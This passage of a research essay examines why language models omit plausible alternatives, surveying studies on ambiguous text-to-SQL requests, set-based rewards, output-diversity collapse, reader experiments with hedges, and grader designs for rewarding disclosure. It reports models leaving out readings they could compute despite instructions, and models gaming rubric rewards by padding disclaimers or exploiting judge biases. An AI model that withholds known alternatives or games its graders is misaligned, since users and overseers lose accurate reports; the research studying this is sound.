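If a model's outage report doesn't mention the disk, it is hard to tell whether the model could have mentioned it. Database questions allow a cleaner test. A model translates an analyst's plain-English request for a number into SQL, the standard database query language. Some requests have two reasonable readings, and a program can check which one the model's query computes.

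*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of "average rental price per day" for films. One reading averages the films' daily prices, and the other divides the average price by the average rental length. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first reading gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00 and the second gives $6 / 4 = $1.50.

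### Three requests that differ in one phrase

Xu and colleagues wrote each request in three versions. The open version can be read in two ways, and each specific version asks for one of those readings, as in "the average of each film's daily price". Everything else stays the same. A model that gets both specific requests right can compute both readings. If it returns only one for the open request, it has left out an answer it could have given.

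The same instructions every time told the model to state any important assumption that the request didn't settle, and to add queries for other readings the request supported. Two of the researchers reviewed the tests without seeing any results and kept a test only if a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. The final collection had 204 tests.

In the tests where a model could compute both readings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both for the open request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. When asked directly for the reading they had left out, the models computed it correctly 72% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. On the film request, all four models averaged the daily prices. Sonnet and Luna mentioned that there was a choice, but only Sonnet also gave the other figures.

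The models did worst on choices that the request doesn't hint at. If an analyst asks for the ten largest values and several items tie for tenth place, the query can return exactly ten rows or include all the tied items. Sonnet returned both versions in one of the 22 tests with ties, and no other model did better.

A model could do well on open requests by listing every reading it can think of, so Xu and colleagues also counted false alarms, where a model offers the other reading or calls the choice open even though the wording of a specific request has settled it. No model offered the other reading, and each called the choice open in at most one of 204 responses. The models could therefore have mentioned alternatives much more often without bothering users with needless ones.

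### Why a single reference answer hides the omission

Most benchmarks of this kind store one correct answer per question. One question in BIRD, a benchmark built on real databases, asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a particular bank. The stored answer, 2,260, counts an account once for every matching row. Counting each account only once gives 55. A model gets full credit for answering 2,260, whether or not it mentions the other way of counting, and no credit for answering 55.

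Xu and colleagues confirmed that 79 BIRD questions had two valid readings with different answers. The four models scored 25% against the stored answers and 57% when either reading counted as correct. On these questions, the benchmark largely measures whether a model makes the same unstated choice of reading as the people who wrote the stored answers.

A developer who used such scores as a training reward would give a model no reason to mention the second reading. But the study tested finished models without changing their training, so it doesn't show that a training reward caused the omissions. The models might equally have learned the behaviour from ordinary text, in which analysts usually report one number.

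### Did the models notice the choice?

These omissions count as reporting failures, but a specific request also shows the model that the second reading exists. A model may be able to divide one average by another without realizing that the open request could mean this.

The models' explanations help show whether a model noticed an alternative that it left out. Depending on the model, the explanations mentioned that the choice was open in 38% to 70% of all tests. Even when the explanation mentioned this and the model could compute both readings, it returned only one of them in 10% to 65% of cases. The model had clearly noticed the choice in those cases, but it may not have noticed when its explanation didn't mention one.

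Models reported more alternatives when they were asked to list them first. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had models list the possible readings of a request and then answer each one separately. Sonnet returned both readings for 78 of 111 open requests, up from 64 when it did everything in one step, and GPT-6 Sol improved from 47 to 62. Neither model became less accurate on specific requests. Some of the omissions therefore happened because the models didn't look for a second reading, which a separate step can fix without a more capable model.

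The second reading of a database request is a stronger alternative than the disk, because both readings fit the question as worded. If models omit alternatives this good when told to include them, they probably omit less likely ones too, although the study didn't test that.

### Paying for several answers

Puri and colleagues changed the reward so that a model gains by naming alternatives. Their model gives K different answers, and earns a point for each one on a list of accepted answers. If it repeats an answer, it earns nothing. In one version, the model also states a confidence for each answer, and the grader subtracts the Brier score averaged over the answers:

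R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and qᵢ is the stated confidence.

If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the average reward. With K = 3, a failing disk with a 20% chance of being right adds 0.2 − 0.16/3, or about 0.15, while an absurd cause adds nothing. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by listing its three most likely causes, and the disk would be second on that list.

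The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks. In the medical task, the model reads a patient's symptoms, and the accepted answers are all the conditions a doctor should consider. The second task uses the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, where several answers may be plausible but only one is right. The third consists of short programming problems, which have a clear goal but many correct solutions.

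The table shows results for the version without confidence scores. For diagnosis, coverage is the share of the three answers that are on the accepted list. For HotpotQA, it is the chance that the three answers include the right one. For programming, it is the average number of correct programs out of three.

| Training and prompt | Diagnosis, coverage | Diagnosis, first answer right | HotpotQA, coverage | Programming, correct |
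|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for three answers | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Trained on one answer, asked three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Trained on one answer, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Trained on three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1.35 |

On diagnosis, training models to give sets of answers raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered first-answer accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42. The accuracy figure seems to use a stricter standard than coverage, since a model's first answer would otherwise be right more often than its average one. The single-answer model's first-answer accuracy also fell to 0.42 when the researchers asked it for three answers, so writing a list is a likelier cause of the drop than training on sets. On the programming problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

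The single-answer model's coverage of 0.67 also shows that its training hadn't erased the alternatives. It produced much better lists than the untrained model, although it had never been rewarded for a second diagnosis. But changing the prompt doesn't always recover what a model could learn to report. A model trained to give one answer with a calibrated confidence had a coverage of 0.65 when it was asked three times and only 0.49 when it was asked for a list, compared with 0.77 after training on sets.

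One patient had a fever and chest pain and was coughing up blood. In its written reasoning, the single-answer model considered pneumonia, lung cancer and a fungal infection before settling on tuberculosis. Pneumonia and lung cancer were both on the accepted list, but the model left them out of its answer.

Training on sets of answers can also teach a model to overstate how complete its list is. On HotpotQA, the model's confidences in its three answers tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. An engineer reading an outage report written this way would conclude that one of the listed causes must be responsible.

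### Following instructions or following a habit

A model may give one answer because the prompt asks for one. That explains much of the diagnosis result, where a different prompt was enough to get models to give alternatives. It can't fully explain the database result, where the instructions asked for other readings and the models still left many out.

Training can also teach a model to commit to one answer. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate reference answers to questions about short passages. Ambiguous questions had several reference answers and clear ones had one. Before training, when told to look for different readings, the model gave every accepted answer for 45.5% of the ambiguous questions. After training, it did so for 20.3%. The original data contained far more clear questions than ambiguous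 ones. The researchers repeated the ambiguous questions until they outnumbered the clear ones, but the model still learned to commit to one answer.

On a set of database questions, imitation instead raised the same measure from 3.8% to 58.8%. Rewarding the model in training for covering the accepted answers worked better on both sets, giving 61.0% on the passages and 74.1% on the databases. So whether a model leaves out alternatives depends on the examples and the reward, and training can reverse the tendency.

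Saparina and Lapata argue that only targeted training recovers the missing readings, and that different prompts and repeated sampling cannot. This seems to conflict with the database study by Xu and colleagues, but the two studies tested models with very different abilities. Before training, the small Qwen model produced the right query for only 22% of the clear database questions, so it often couldn't have computed a second reading. The four newer models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly.

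### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of answers?

A model might also leave out an alternative because training has made the model very unlikely to produce it. Right-or-wrong scoring pushes a model towards its most likely answer, as the earlier outage example showed. Training can narrow the range of answers a model gives even when several are equally right.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions. In one type, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. The researchers measure diversity as the chance that two correct answers are different solutions,

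1 − Σ q²,

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. A model that splits its answers evenly between two solutions scores 0.5, and one that always gives the same solution scores 0.

When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on five types of problem with three methods, diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22.

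The reward has no preference between two correct solutions, but a small early lead can still grow. Suppose a model gives one correct solution with probability x, another with probability y, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. In the simplest form of reward training, the logarithm of x / y grows at the rate

(x − y)(1 − x − y).

With x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, the rate is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the more common solution's lead grows. The model gives that solution more often, so training reinforces it more often. Eventually the less common solution hardly ever appears in practice answers, and training has little chance to make it common again.

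Leading models already give a narrow range of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on all 1,024 of its attempts at one set of colouring problems, but eight attempts at the same problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. This result doesn't show which stage of training narrowed the range.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for that stage in the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a version from each stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

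| Model | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from imitation and preference training, and reinforcement learning alone caused little of it. The Think model lost the most at the imitation stage, where it copied the reasoning of only two other models. But some of the loss was useful because it removed wrong answers. On one programming test, only 38% of the loss remained when the researchers compared just the correct answers.

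This seems milder than the narrowing that d'Aliberti and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. Two colourings of the same network are different solutions, but a measure of meaning might rate them as nearly identical. The effect also varies by task. On grade-school mathematics, the Instruct model's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Narrowing isn't inevitable, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give answers that are too varied.

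### Can training put a right answer out of reach?

A narrower range does the most harm if it removes answers that are right. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model many attempts at a problem and checking whether at least one succeeds. In several 2025 studies, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them when given many. A popular interpretation was that the training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

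Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found that much of this evidence was weak. Only one of nine published models showed a statistically supported reversal, and that result was narrow and lost its support after a correction for testing nine models. Limits on response length had also distorted the comparisons, because base models reached the limit more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did fall behind their base model after roughly 10 to 60 attempts, but two 7-billion-parameter models didn't.

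The real losses came from a small group of problems. Yang describes two that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, training helped with hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Giving it the beginning of a correct solution rarely helped.

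Training can also extend what a model can do. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that learned to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, it solved 33 problems that its starting model couldn't, and failed on only one that the starting model solved. Together, these results suggest that reinforcement learning often makes correct alternatives rarer but rarely eliminates them. For outages, Yang's stuck problems are the worrying case, because a trained model might always blame the configuration for an unusual failure that its base version sometimes traced to the disk.

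### An answer that never comes up may still be known

A model may still be able to report that an answer is possible even if it never gives that answer in a hundred attempts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer survey questions as people with different backgrounds. In 57% of the combinations they repeated, it gave the same answer all 50 times. They then asked it to estimate how the whole population would answer. The pooled individual answers scored 0.46 and the direct estimate scored 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the real survey and 1 is no overlap. Asking a model for a list of causes with probabilities may similarly reveal more than asking it for the cause many times.

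Asking a model directly for an alternative it left out can also fail. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of everyday decisions, such as personal choice over the wishes of a group. The models soon chose that side by default. With more training, they also stopped choosing the other side when told to, and could no longer identify which answer expressed it.

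Much of this ability came back after the researchers briefly trained a Llama model to identify which answer matched each side. On new questions, its success at both identifying and choosing the requested side rose from near zero to over 90%, while it mostly kept its trained preference. The practice questions resembled the test instructions, which may account for some of the improvement. Some of the models could also still argue for the other side in their own words when they no longer picked it from two options.

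## Does disclosing weak considerations help readers?

Readers have limited time, and extra information can make their judgments worse, so reporting more of the alternatives that models leave out may not help them. Most experiments with readers have tested hedges on single answers, and only a few have tested alternatives like the failing disk.

### Learning what a hedge means

Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Players saw a hard question about a country's capital and either relied on Marvin's answer or chose to look up the capital. They earned 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 point for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for looking it up.

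One group of 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's". They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain or simply stated the answer. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. An engineer would therefore probably read the unhedged outage report as confident.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and got feedback after every round. For one group, Marvin always sounded certain when it was right and always hedged when it was wrong. These players learned to use the hedges almost perfectly within about 20 rounds and made the right choice 97% of the time overall.

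For another group, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the next 30, even though Marvin's hedges were then accurate. For the last group, Marvin hedged five right answers early on. These players chose correctly only 66% of the time at first, but 98% afterward. Early overconfidence therefore hurt players' choices for longer than early underconfidence did. The groups were small, though, and the researchers had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants, so typical users may learn more slowly.

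Marvin's hedges were also unrealistically informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models were wrong 64.0% of the time when they hedged and 40.2% of the time when they didn't, and 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would catch about a quarter of the errors, and more than a third of the answers they checked would be correct.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tests two ways of adding hedges to an AI partner's turns. When researchers hedged exactly the turns that were wrong, people accepted 34% of them, compared with 59% without hedges, and accepted right turns about as often as before. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty marked 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the marked wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be chance, while acceptance of the marked right turns fell from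 87% to 49%. If every turn counts equally, the model-based hedges prevented about as many mistakes as they caused.

### Hedges that make people more careful

A hedge can help readers even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, whether or not they were right. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw general ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". All participants could use other sources.

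| What people saw | Questions answered correctly | Agreement with the AI | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2% | – | – |
| AI answers, no hedges | 63.9% | 80.9% | 3.25 |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 74.8% | 2.91 |
| AI answers, general hedges | 67.9% | 77.6% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges improved accuracy by almost nine percentage points. General hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People did best without the AI, which is less surprising given that half of its answers were wrong.

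The benefit of hedging depends on how often the system is wrong. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those effects stayed the same, randomly placed first-person hedges would help only when the system was wrong more than about 26% of the time, or about 43% for general hedges. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that adding a standard disclaimer to every answer from an accurate model could do more harm than good.

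First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, even though they helped people answer correctly. One participant called the system "very non-committal". A developer who trains a model on user ratings could therefore remove helpful hedges. Annotators' slight bias against hedged text could have the same effect.

### Removing claims or marking them

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared marking doubtful claims with leaving them out. They asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists and to read biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the claims were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

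| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Trust in the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful claims highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Reliable claims highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful claims removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful claims made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing doubtful claims or making them vague led to better judgments than highlighting them. People also trusted those versions more and didn't rate them as significantly less complete. This seems to strongly support leaving doubtful claims out.

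But human fact-checkers had already found the "doubtful" claims to be false. Deleting a known error does readers no harm, but a model that deletes every claim with a 20% chance of being right will delete some true ones. During an outage, nobody can yet label the disk theory false. Do and Geyer acknowledge that a system using real estimates could hide correct information, and they say their conclusions don't cover high-stakes decisions that need human checking.

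How a system marks doubt also affects how readers respond. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations within an answer made people less likely to click links or search the web. Some readers may take such marks to mean that someone has already checked the answer. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of unhedged answers in the same group.

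### When irrelevant details weaken a judgment

Psychology research suggests a more general reason for leaving out weak considerations. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of useful evidence. People who learned that a student studied 3 or 31 hours a week made less extreme predictions about the student's grades if they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept.

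In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) repeated the test with 160 students. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, and others expected to explain their reasoning in an interview. The table shows how far their predictions were from the average grade of 3.0.

| Information about the student | Confidential | Expected to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
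| Plus relevant facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Plus relevant facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Expecting to explain themselves made people respond more strongly to everything, including the irrelevant facts. Those facts moved their predictions almost as far towards the average as real contrary evidence did. Some participants worked hard to find meaning in them. One reasoned that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable, and would therefore get poor grades. Engineers often have to justify a diagnosis to colleagues, so they may be prone to the same mistake.

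Readers may do this partly because people normally expect to be told only what matters, as *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart found that irrelevant facts weaken a prediction when they make the person being judged seem less typical of the category, and can strengthen it when they make the person seem more typical.

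This is a good reason to leave the servers' age out of an outage report if it has no bearing on the errors, but not to leave out the disk's read errors, which are evidence for another cause. An engineer who reads about them is right to become less sure that the configuration was the cause.

### Readers who average

Even relevant information can lower a reader's opinion of an explanation. Across seven studies, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, found that people tend to include every favourable point when presenting something, but average the points when judging it. In one study, presenters chose to pay for an addition to make a bundle of products look more expensive, but it made the bundle seem cheaper to evaluators. *Too much information* (2012), a news summary of the research, reports the same pattern for hotel advertisements, scholarships and penalties.

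Suppose one reason in an explanation is worth 9 points to a reader and another is worth 4. A reader who adds the points gives the explanation 13, while one who averages them gives it 6.5 and would have preferred the first reason alone. Human graders who average would encourage a model to leave out weak considerations, even if they didn't object to speculation. Claim precision has the same effect because it is also an average.

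In four further studies, Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people average the values of the items in a bundle when they judge it alone, but add them when they compare two bundles side by side. For example, listing a job at a credit union next to one at Goldman Sachs can hurt a candidate when the résumé is judged alone but help when it is compared with another. Graders who compare two explanations might therefore view an extra consideration more favorably than graders who score one explanation at a time, although these studies didn't test explanations.

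The paradox also concerns how good something looks, which can differ from how useful it is. If a presenter leaves the extra item out of a bundle, the evaluator thinks more highly of the bundle but gets less. The same could happen with an explanation that omits the disk.

### Mentioning the other side

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it includes points against its own case, whether or not it answers them. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, found that adding a small amount of negative information to a positive description can make people like a product more. The effect occurred when people read with little effort, and it depended on the order of the information. So a writer who admits a weakness doesn't always lose readers' approval.

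That is only limited support for disclosure, because a reader can be more persuaded without being better informed. If graders respond like these consumers, a model could learn to mention a harmless flaw to make its main claim more attractive.

Answering an opposing point can help a reader more directly. An engineer who notices the read errors in the log will wonder whether the disk caused the failure. If the failing service never used that disk, saying so would save the engineer an unnecessary check. In the running example, the evidence doesn't rule the disk out, so an honest report has to leave it as a possible cause and give its probability.

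### Could it change what the reader does?

Whether a consideration could change the reader's decision is a more useful test than probability or length. Suppose the engineer first undoes the configuration change, which leaves a 30% chance that the errors continue. Checking the disk takes 10 minutes and gives a clear answer, while a full search for the cause takes three hours.

If the explanation doesn't mention the disk, the engineer goes straight to the full search, which adds 0.3 × 180 = 54 minutes on average. If it does, the engineer checks the disk first and needs the full search only in the remaining 10% of cases, which adds 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 180 = 21 minutes. One sentence about the disk therefore saves an average of 33 minutes per outage. With these times, checking the disk is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is the cause is above about 1.7%, far below the 50% threshold under a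 grader that gives and deducts equal points.

A 20% chance that a script rather than a person made the bad change is useless for this decision, because the engineer would undo the change either way. But a 1% chance that an intruder made it could matter a great deal, because the engineer would want to preserve evidence before undoing anything. The test requires the writer to know what the reader can do, and a manager and an engineer may need different considerations from the same investigation.

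*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) provides the closest evidence on showing people real alternatives. AI agents can analyze the same data in several defensible ways and get different results. People who saw several analyses gave extreme results much less weight than people who saw only one (effect size −0.63), and their final beliefs were closer to the median of all the analyses. The median isn't necessarily right, but someone who sees only one result can't tell whether it is unusual.

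The alternatives also took more mental effort to understand. Going from three analyses to nine mostly had smaller effects than going from one to several. An outage report with two or three causes may therefore provide most of the benefit of a much longer list, with less risk that the reader will miss the important cause.

### From trivia to technical explanations

In the trivia and medical experiments, people saw one answer at a time, so they could use a hedge only to decide whether to trust that answer. A technical explanation can also list what else to check, which may make its hedges more useful. But Marvin's players got immediate feedback 50 times in a row, whereas an engineer may wait days to learn the cause of an outage and may never see a similar one. Engineers could therefore take much longer than the players did to learn how to interpret hedges.

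Engineers also need to distinguish a 20% possibility from a 2% one, and none of the hedging experiments tested this. The model's wording may not help them. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine models to describe probability estimates using fixed lists of phrases, such as "unlikely" and "very likely". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same estimate, but they didn't reliably choose phrases that matched the size of the numbers, even when given the exact figures. Printing "20%" beside the disk would avoid that problem, although some readers misunderstand numerical probabilities too.

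The consumer and persuasion studies apply less well here because most of them measured how much people liked something. That makes them better evidence of how a grader might score an explanation than of whether an engineer would find the fault. The dilution experiments are more relevant because they measured how people used evidence, but the facts they added were deliberately irrelevant, so the results can't show how an engineer would respond to an unlikely cause that is still worth checking.

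## How should disclosure of weak considerations be rewarded?

Mentioning the failing disk saves the engineer about half an hour on average, but most graders would give the model no credit for it or take points off. Developers could change the reward in several ways, which differ in what the grader has to know, but a model could game all of them.

| Design | What it pays for | What the grader needs | How a model could game it |
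|---|---|---|---|
| Free labelled guesses | Any guess that proves right | A way to recognize labels, and the real cause | Label everything and list everything |
| Points for caveats | Caveats that match the rubric | A list of expected caveats | Add stock disclaimers |
| Credit for valid alternatives | Naming the disk when the logs support it | A list of valid alternatives, and cases with none | Learn what the list's writers usually include |
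| Gain over the reader's belief | Moving the reader from 5% to 20% on the disk | The reader's starting belief, and the real cause | Report one idea under two names |
| Reader's forecast or decision | A reader who predicts or chooses well | Readers, or a good simulation, and the real cause | Exploit quirks of the simulated reader |

### Free guesses, if they are labelled

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right cause and deducts 1 for a wrong one, but waives the deduction when the report labels the cause as a guess. If the disk has a 20% chance of being the cause, naming it as a guess earns 0.2 points on average, whereas stating it flatly loses 0.6. But if the configuration has a 70% chance, labelling it as a guess earns 0.7 and stating it flatly earns only 0.4. The model would therefore label every claim as a guess and list every cause that has any chance of being right.

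The grader can help by giving labelled guesses half credit and deducting 0.02 points for each one to account for the reader's time.

| Claim | State it flatly | Label it as a guess | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad configuration (70%) | +0.40 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Failing disk (20%) | −0.60 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Long shot (2%) | −0.96 | −0.01 | 0 |

The model now names the disk as a guess and leaves out the unlikely possibility. It still states the configuration as fact, because unhedged statements score best when the model is more than about 65% confident. If a wrong unhedged statement lost 9 points instead of 1, that threshold would rise to about 95%.

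This is an easy change to make to an existing grader, but a single label covers probabilities from 4% to 95%. The engineer would learn that the disk is a possibility, but not how likely it is. Leniency may also change a model's style more than its content, as may have happened with the image-description model that learned to hedge more.

### Points for caveats

A rubric could instead include a criterion such as "mentions other possible causes". Developers already use many criteria of this kind, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that they can work badly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, each with its own rubric. Across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to those that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to those that reward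 it for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

The model judge used in training was fairly reliable, agreeing with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer criteria met | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Average length (characters) | 2,086 | 5,778 |
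| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's on 78.4%. A model can therefore satisfy far more caveat criteria while its answers get worse. The disclaimers themselves may not have lowered quality, since the rubric rewarded many other things too.

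Judges also give credit for missing caveats. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge passed a criterion that all three panel members rejected. In 16.6% of them, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. A judge might therefore pass a report on a criterion like "names the disk and explains why it is less likely" even if the report never gives the explanation.

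A model may also learn quickly to exploit a bonus for caveats. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge, and models exploited those with a positive link to good answers within 120 training steps but took more than 450 to exploit those with a clear negative link. Good answers to hard questions often contain caveats, so a caveat bonus would probably belong to the first group. Exploiting such a bonus can lower the quality of a model's answers. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on the medical test HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for one trained without it.

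A rubric written by a model may even reward an answer for leaving out how weak the evidence is. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave 15 of its 100 points for using no hedging and 20 for answering 0.0% on prevention. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents support no estimate scored 36.

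Rubrics from eleven models gave a dishonest answer at least as many points as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. These rates depend heavily on the model used to check for dishonesty. On 45 especially hard tasks, changing only that model moved the rate from 33% to 76%.

The researchers had also prepared a certificate for each task, listing which claims the evidence permits and which it prohibits. Rubrics based on these certificates never failed on the 45 hard tasks. This result is partly due to the setup, since the checker used the same certificates to identify dishonest answers. Still, it suggests that caveat points work better when someone has worked out in advance what the evidence allows.

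Yang and colleagues try to make rubrics harder to game by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They grade all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, ignoring half the criteria raised the average score that a stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions, the score rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. The science model also met 64.8% of the criteria about limitations, compared with 52.4% under ordinary training. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no such improvement on limitations.

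The best scores during training hardly changed, so dropout mainly slows the later decline. Dropout is less effective when several criteria are nearly the same. If three criteria all ask for caveats and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together. But dropout doesn't change the average balance between criteria, so it can't fix a rubric that puts 90% of its weight on adding material.

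### Credit for valid alternatives

A grader can reward naming specific alternatives instead of rewarding caveats in general. Someone first lists the causes that the logs support, whether or not they turn out to be the actual cause. The disk would be on that list because of the read errors. Suppose naming a listed cause scores +1 point and naming an unlisted one scores −1. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the disk being listed, naming it has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 points, and the disk's 20% chance of being the actual cause no longer affects that score.

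The grader also has to deduct points for false alarms, which Xu and colleagues counted in their database study. Otherwise, the model will name every alternative it can generate. If the grader gave credit for merely saying that a choice exists, it would reward warnings that don't include an answer. Developers could test for false alarms about outages by pairing each log with a copy in which a health check rules out the disk as the cause. If a model names the disk both times, it is probably doing so out of habit.

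It seems possible to do well on both measures. Xu and colleagues' system first looked for choices that a request left open, then answered each reading separately. The share of open requests for which it returned every reading was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than with a single answer, and it was no less precise on clear requests. A developer could try this method before changing any reward.

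The list takes a lot of work to write, and a model can learn the writers' habits. If they usually include disks and never include clock errors, the model will do the same. It would also lose points for naming an unusual cause that the writers missed, even though the engineer may need the most help in those cases. Since a cause with a 20% probability earns the same credit as one with a 2% probability, the grading doesn't reward the model for saying which is more likely.

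### Paying for what the reader didn't know

In the early 2000s, the economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules for groups that maintain a shared forecast. Anyone can change the forecast, and whoever does receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Repeating what the group already believes earns nothing, and making the forecast worse loses money on average.

An explanation grader could treat the reader's belief as the old forecast. Let b be the probability that the reader gives a cause before reading, and q the probability stated in the report. Let x be 1 if it was the cause and 0 if it wasn't. If the report doesn't mention the cause, the grader scores b. Mentioning it therefore changes the Brier penalty by

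(b − x)² − (q − x)²,

where a positive number is a gain. If the model believes the probability is p, each average penalty is the squared distance from p plus p(1 − p). The p(1 − p) parts cancel, which leaves an expected gain of

(p − b)² − (q − p)².

The model can't change the first part, and the second is smallest when q = p. This reward is therefore a proper scoring rule, and an honest report gains (p − b)² on average, which is never negative.

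Suppose the engineer initially gives the disk a 5% chance and the model gives it 20%. On average, stating 20% would gain 0.15² = 0.0225, claiming 50% would lose 0.0675, and blaming the disk outright would lose about 0.62. Leaving the disk out scores 0. Any stated figure between 5% and 35% scores better than that, so the model can benefit from mentioning the disk even if it states its belief only roughly.

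The same calculation with the logarithmic score gives an honest gain of

p ln(p / b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − b)),

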